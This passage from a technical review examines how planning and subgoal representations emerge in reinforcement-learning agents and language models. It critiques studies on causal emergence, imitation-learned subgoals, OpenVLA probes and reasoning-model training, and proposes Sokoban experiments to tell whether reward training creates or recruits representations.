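These steps discard a lot. Anything that cancels out within a group disappears from its average. The calculation also treats the activations as Gaussian, in which case the information shared by two variables depends only on their correlation ρ:

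I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

This captures only linear relations, so it would give the example with two random bits a score of zero. The researchers transformed the activations to make each unit's values closer to Gaussian, but that doesn't make the relations between units linear.

They trained agents in six environments: Pendulum, LunarLander, BipedalWalker, Walker2D, Ant and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. In each environment, they compared two learning algorithms and networks with and without memory, with ten runs of a million steps for every combination.

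Pigozzi and Levin summarised how causal emergence changed during training with descriptors such as its trend, range and number of peaks, rather than reporting a simple rise or fall. They reduced these descriptors to two dimensions, then compared the overall direction of change with the direction associated with higher reward. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and −1 means they are opposite. The score was 1.00 in LunarLander, 0.99 in Pendulum and 0.86 in BipedalWalker, but only 0.49 in Ant, 0.35 in Walker2D and −0.95 in Crafter. From one step to the next, the average score was close to zero in every environment.

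High scores are easy to get in two dimensions, where even two random directions have an average score of 0.64 if we ignore the sign. Causal emergence did score higher than random projections, but its scores were not significantly different from those of ordinary statistics such as the entropy or size of the activations. The change of sign in Crafter also makes the measure harder to use on a new task, because we wouldn't know in advance which direction to expect.

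The prediction results are somewhat stronger. Pigozzi and Levin trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, to predict a run's final reward from the first fifth of training. In all six environments, causal emergence predicted final reward better than any one of five ordinary statistics. But the five statistics together predicted it better than causal emergence alone in four environments, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding causal emergence to the five improved the predictions in three environments and made no difference in the other three.

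The five statistics omit the obvious first predictor to try, the reward the agent had already earned. A run that is doing well after a fifth of training will often finish well, and causal emergence might predict the outcome only because it reflects this early success. The forest may also have learned to recognise the training method. The paper gives one result per environment, which suggests that runs with different algorithms and networks went into the same forest. If one algorithm usually earns more, any statistic that differs between algorithms will help predict reward. Pigozzi and Levin say that they can't establish whether causal emergence drives learning.

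The study also can't show exactly when changes happened. The researchers say they recorded activations every 5,000 steps, but their total of 50,400 test episodes implies 21 checkpoints per run, or one every 50,000 steps.

### Choosing where to probe

Researchers can use a measure that doesn't require naming concepts to choose which checkpoints to examine more closely. For example, the closely spaced checkpoints in Bush and colleagues' Sokoban run end before 120 million transitions. If such a measure jumped at that point, they would have a reason to probe around it.

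Estimating the local learning coefficient at one checkpoint takes far more computation than training a linear probe, so it would make more sense to first run successive checkpoints on the same boards and measure how much their action probabilities differ. A researcher could then estimate the coefficient only around the largest changes and in long stretches where behaviour seems stable. The method should work in Sokoban even though nobody knows the best achievable return, R_max, because the estimate uses only differences in regret, and R_max cancels out of these.

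The coefficient could also help show whether a change is abrupt, though a sharp rise wouldn't settle the question. As with the ten-step route earlier, a gradual gain in the reliability of each move can greatly raise the chance of completing a long sequence. Regret can then fall steeply without any sudden change inside the network, and the coefficient may rise steeply too because it is based on regret. Separate coefficients for different layers would be more useful if one layer changed suddenly while the others changed slowly. Checkpoints must also be close enough together to show the change and not just the plateaus on either side.

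If an agent encodes a concept but doesn't use it, changing the weights that encode it doesn't affect regret, so those weights add nothing to the coefficient λ. A linear probe could find the concept at that stage, but λ might not rise until the agent began to rely on it. Causal emergence has the opposite weakness, because it can change when activations reorganise in ways that don't affect the agent's moves.

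We can't tell from either number what the agent learned. Elliott and colleagues were able to interpret the rise from 126 to 329 because they could draw the agent's policy in every state and see that the agent had begun to go to the cheese. A similar rise in a Sokoban agent might come from longer plans, better recognition of deadlocks or a new way of choosing between boxes. To find out which, researchers would need to use probes and interventions on the checkpoints before and after the rise.

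## Agents whose representations predate reinforcement learning

The Sokoban agents start from random weights, so any plan they represent must have formed during reward training. Many newer agents are first pretrained to predict text or imitate recorded behaviour, so a plan representation in the finished agent could have formed in either stage. To find out when it emerged, researchers have to determine what the network already represented when reward training began, and what it gained or began to use during reward training.

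Reinforcement learning might create a new representation or connect an existing one to the agent's choices. The agent's behaviour could change in the same way and at the same time in either case.

### Subgoals learned by imitation

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google studied a network that had never received a reward. The agent moves around a seven-by-seven gridworld with four walls and eight coloured squares. It has to step on certain colours in a set order, and stepping on a wrong one ends the episode. The researchers built every task from a set of four subgoals, each a fixed pair of colours. With the colours numbered 0 to 7, the subgoals are 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7, and one task is 0-1, then 4-5, then 2-3.

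They used an exact algorithm to generate solutions to 16 tasks of three subgoals each, on random boards. They then trained a six-layer transformer from scratch on these recordings. It learned to predict the next action a and, with a small weight λ, the next observation o, by minimising

−Σ_t [ln p(a_t | o_1, …, o_t) + λ ln p(o_{t+1} | o_1, …, o_t)]

The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for tasks or subgoals. But a network can predict the demonstrator's next moves better if it infers where the demonstrator is heading.

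The researchers trained linear probes to read the current subgoal after each layer, at five points between 16,000 and 256,000 training steps. Accuracy was about 30 per cent in the early layers and jumped to about 50 per cent roughly halfway through the network. Random guessing among four equally common subgoals would be 25 per cent accurate. The first few steps towards one colour are often also steps towards another, which makes the subgoal hard to identify early on, so 50 per cent is better than it sounds. As an episode goes on and it becomes clearer where the demonstrator is going, the probe assigns more probability to the correct subgoal.

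In networks trained beyond 100,000 steps, probes on the layers close to the output performed worse. The neighbouring checkpoints are at 64,000 and 128,000 steps, so the decline could have started anywhere between them. Perhaps the last layers need only the next move, and a network that has become better at turning subgoals into moves no longer represents the subgoal in those layers. Something similar may happen in AlphaZero, where scores for threats peak in an early block and fall in later ones.

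Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether they could steer the network towards a subgoal. For each subgoal they trained a matrix U, called a controller, that changes the activations e at one layer while the network's own weights stay fixed:

e ← e + Ue

They then switched on the controllers in the right order for a new task of six subgoals, twice as long as any in the recordings. None of its five transitions between subgoals occurs in the 16 training tasks. The network completed it with a high success rate. The researchers used subgoal labels to train the controllers, so some of the skill could be in the controllers themselves. But each gridworld controller is linear and has only about 8,000 adjustable numbers, so the network probably finds the way around walls.

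Controllers worked best in the middle of the network and generally worked better after longer training. The network therefore became easier to steer towards subgoals as it trained, while its representations of those subgoals faded near the output.

Imitation didn't always produce these representations. When λ was very low, some networks never learned them, although the researchers suspect this is specific to their environment.

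### Rewarding subgoals instead of moves

The researchers next tried to teach the network the six-subgoal task by reward alone, giving 1 for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise. They first used a version of GRPO, a common method for training language models. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. When the pretrained network sampled its moves one at a time, it reproduced sequences from the recordings but didn't produce new orders of subgoals. It succeeded about once in a million attempts, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from.

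Their alternative, which they call internal reinforcement learning, applies reward to choices made inside the network:

1. They freeze the pretrained network and train a second one, the metacontroller, on recordings without subgoal labels. It produces a short code z, which a decoder turns into a controller. During this stage it sees the whole recording, including the future, and learns codes that help the frozen network predict the demonstrator's actions.
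2. A switch β between 0 and 1 determines how much of the old code to replace with a newly proposed code z̃:

   z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

After training, β stays near 0 most of the time and jumps towards 1 when the demonstrator changes subgoal. A policy that sees only present and past activations then replaces the part that saw the future. Reward trains this policy alone, and it chooses a new code only when the switch turns on.

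The policy benefits mainly from having far fewer choices to make. If each code reliably led to one of the four subgoals, random choices would produce the correct sequence of six subgoals once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. The reward also has to be credited to about six choices instead of dozens of moves. Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate, while every other method tested failed to learn within a million episodes.

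One of those methods chose a new code at every step. It started with a higher success rate than the other failed methods but didn't improve. So besides exploring with codes, the agent needs to keep each choice long enough for reward to reinforce it. Another method trained the network and the metacontroller together instead of freezing the network first. Its success rate stayed close to zero, and in most settings the switch turned on only once, at the beginning. The useful division into subgoals therefore seems to depend on the earlier prediction training.

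The experiment freezes the pretrained network, so reward training can recruit representations already in it but can't create new ones there. The result shows that an agent can learn a long task using subgoals it has already learned by imitation. Ordinary reward training might work differently because it changes the network's weights.

### A robot model trained without reward

OpenVLA is a network with seven billion weights that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. It learned by behavioural cloning, which means copying recorded movements. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) describe it as trained with policy-based reinforcement learning, and they count behavioural cloning as a special case. Because no reward was involved, their results concern what an agent might already represent before reward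 training starts and are not evidence about reward training itself.

The researchers tested whether OpenVLA's activations predict how the scene will change. They could have asked a probe to predict the next image's embedding, the vector that encodes what the camera sees. But consecutive images are almost identical, so the probe would score well by copying the present one. They therefore trained probes to predict the difference

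Δe = e_{t+K} − e_t

for K of 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps, on 400 episodes of simulated tasks. The best probes had an R² between 0.09 and 0.18 for one step ahead and between 0.52 and 0.67 for thirty. Changes over one step are mostly noise, which probably explains why the more distant future was easier to predict.

The baseline probes received only the present embedding, and the best probes with access to activations did better in every comparison. However, 12 of the 16 best probes received the embedding as well as the activations, so they had more information than the baseline. The researchers also picked the best of several layers. A randomly initialised copy of OpenVLA would have been a useful further control.

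OpenVLA is also trained to output the arm's next movement, and that movement causes much of the change in the scene. A probe could therefore do well even if the activations encoded only the present scene and the intended movement, with no separate prediction of the result.

More pretraining seemed to increase the advantage of activations over the embedding baseline. In an early version of OpenVLA, activations often beat the baseline but sometimes lost to it. Versions that developers had trained further on the test tasks also showed a smaller advantage than the main model. Molinari and colleagues call the comparison with the early version a hint that the representation emerges during training, and it can't be more than a hint because it uses only one early checkpoint.

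### Two stages in what language models write

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, often on maths problems. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. According to a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, this training tends to have two stages. The model first becomes reliable at basic skills, while its answers get shorter. It then learns strategic reasoning, and its answers get longer. The two experimental studies the survey cites for this pattern measured text and the probabilities of tokens (words or parts of words), and did not find it by probing activations for plans.

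In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) followed eight language and vision-language models through training. They collected short phrases from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted phrases in these groups, such as "let's try a different approach", as planning and all other text as execution.

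Early in training, the models quickly became more certain of their execution tokens. To follow the planning phrases, the researchers measured how varied they were:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of phrase i. This rose steadily in the Qwen models and, after a delay, in Llama, as answers became longer and more accurate. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the models were getting better at planning itself.

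But H only measures how varied the phrases are. A model that uses four phrases equally often has an H of 1.39, and one that uses eight has 2.08, whether or not the extra phrases are useful. Longer answers also leave more room for rare phrases. Even if the models did become better strategists, we can't tell from the phrases whether they had represented their later steps before writing them. Some stronger models also had little or no first stage, perhaps because they already had the basic skills.

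*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared three systems: a language model with 1.5 billion weights, a transformer with about 14,000 weights that learned a small sliding puzzle from scratch, and a random graph with no neural network, in which training adjusted the probability of moving from one node to the next. In all three, reward rose quickly and then slowly, while successful solutions became shorter and then longer.

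The graph has no activations that could store a plan, yet it produced the same curves. So reward and length alone can't show that a language model has begun to represent plans, even if they mark a real change in its training.

In the puzzle, the researchers also counted how many different situations the small transformer distinguished. They treated two histories as the same situation if the network gave nearly the same probabilities to everything that could follow. At first the network treated almost all histories alike. It learned to distinguish them in the first stage, and many merged again in the second as solutions began to share steps. Hu, Cai and colleagues suggest, based on the resulting diagrams, that most of the large-scale structure was in place by the end of the first stage. This doesn't fit well with the survey's summary, in which the links between basic skills form slowly during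 the second stage. The count is based on output probabilities, and this network had no pretraining for reinforcement learning to build on.

### What activations add

The best-known activation evidence for recruitment concerns backtracking, when a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model made from it. They ran the base model on text written by the reasoning model, recorded the base model's activations shortly before each backtrack, and subtracted the average activation to get a direction.

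Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, as judged by how often it wrote words such as "wait". Adding it to the base model had no such effect. A direction computed from the reasoning model's own activations was similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. We would expect these results if later training had connected something the base model already represented to a new behaviour.

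But that later training was distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's reasoning, so the result isn't about reward training either. The direction was also active in much of the text where no backtracking followed, and Ward and colleagues think it is only part of the mechanism. A tendency to reconsider is different from a plan of future steps.

Distillation may be a poor guide to what reinforcement learning does. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models, using directions from the base model and heuristics from the reasoning model. This recovered very different shares of performance for reward-trained and distilled models, and the researchers conclude that the two kinds of training teach different things.

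*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) looked for attention heads that become important for solving maths problems after further training. Across checkpoints saved every 500 steps, training with GRPO produced far fewer such heads than supervised training did. This is consistent with recruitment of existing representations, but a new representation might also need only a few heads. The study didn't test whether any of these heads carried plans.

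In a preliminary run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), reward training left activations almost unchanged on a set of test prompts. Their cosine similarity to the base models' activations was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for distilled models. The researchers draw no conclusion about reinforcement learning in general. The result gives only limited support for recruitment, because a probe should keep working on a model that has barely changed.

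Several studies from 2026 probe language models for future steps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on a navigation task. A small nonlinear probe predicted the model's next move with 66 per cent accuracy from activations after it had written out its reasoning. Activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting the next five moves together, with all five correct 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing among four directions would get all five right 0.1 per cent of the time, but this baseline is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line.

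*Where's the Plan?* (2026) includes a stricter control that tests probes on ordinary text, where there should be little to plan. By eight tokens ahead, the probes predicted tokens no better than guessing from word frequencies. A probe that succeeds at that distance on a planning task is therefore probably detecting information specific to the task. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trained probes to detect whether an action is valid and which facts hold in the current state, but its models learned from examples rather than reward.

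No one seems to have published results from probing the same language model for plans before reinforcement learning and at checkpoints throughout it, though this measurement would matter most here.

### Creation or recruitment

Sokoban would suit this comparison because researchers already know what to look for. They could pretrain a network to imitate recorded games, save it, then train it with reward while saving checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they would probe for future box pushes and edit the activations along the probe's directions.

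As in the fixed-label test described earlier, every checkpoint should receive the same recorded games, and the probes should predict the same future moves. The main outcomes would be:

| Before reward training | After reward training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probes find no plan | Probes find a plan, and edits to it change the moves | Reward training created the representation |
| Probes find a plan, but edits to it have no effect | Edits along the same directions change the moves | Reward training recruited the representation |
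| Probes find a plan, and edits to it change the moves | The same | The network already used the plan, and reward training improved something else |

The first outcome is the hardest to establish, because reward training might only have changed how the network encodes a plan that it already stored nonlinearly after pretraining. Researchers would need to try nonlinear probes on the pretrained network before ruling this out.

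Even a clear change in the table might not be due to reward, because reward training also gives the network more practice, and the network wins more of its games as training continues. To test this, a second copy of the pretrained network could be trained to imitate the games that the reward-trained copy won, for the same number of weight updates. If its plans changed in the same way, imitating good games would be enough to explain the result.

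*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train a language model, OLMo-2, from many pretraining checkpoints. Random rewards carry no information about which actions are good, so if a plan became usable under them too, it was probably close to usable before this training.

Starting reward training from different pretraining checkpoints could also help separate the two explanations. If reward training produces plans even from a checkpoint where no probe can find any, it can probably create them. If it works only from later checkpoints, where plans are already decodable, recruitment is more likely. But later checkpoints are also better in other ways, which could explain that result. A fairer test would pretrain one network on games played by a greedy program that never looks ahead, and another on the same number of games played by a program that plans. Both networks would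 learn how boxes and walls work, but only the second could learn to imitate planned play.

The most direct test would remove the directions that encode plans from the pretrained network's activations and keep them blocked during reinforcement learning. If the network learned just as well and represented its plans in some new way, it didn't need the old representation. If it learned much more slowly, it had probably been relying on the old representation. A control run would block an equal number of unrelated directions.

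Researchers would need closely spaced checkpoints at the start of reward training, because connecting an existing plan representation to the agent's moves might take only a few updates. If the first checkpoint came after those updates, the network could look as though it had used the plan all along.
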